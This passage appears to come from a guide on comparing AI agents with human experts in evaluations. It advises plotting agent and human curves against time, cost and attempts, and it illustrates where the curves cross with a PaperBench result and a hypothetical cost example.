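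The plot against time needs several agent curves, such as those for one, ten and 100 agents working at once. The plot against money should include wages, tokens, processors and the cost of choosing the best result. On the plot against attempts, the measured human curve should end at the number of people who took part. All the curves need uncertainty ranges, which will usually be much wider for humans.

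Agents and humans should have the same access to scores, the same rule for failed attempts and the same method of selecting the winning attempt. A report of the comparison should also describe the human participants' experience with the subject and the AI tools they used, since a strong coding agent greatly changes what a person can do.

Knowing where the agent and human curves cross is often more useful than a single verdict on which is better. On PaperBench, o1 was ahead early and people were ahead after 24 hours. In the hypothetical example where an agent costs $32 and a person costs $824, agents give the better result for budgets below about $3,300, and people do for larger budgets.
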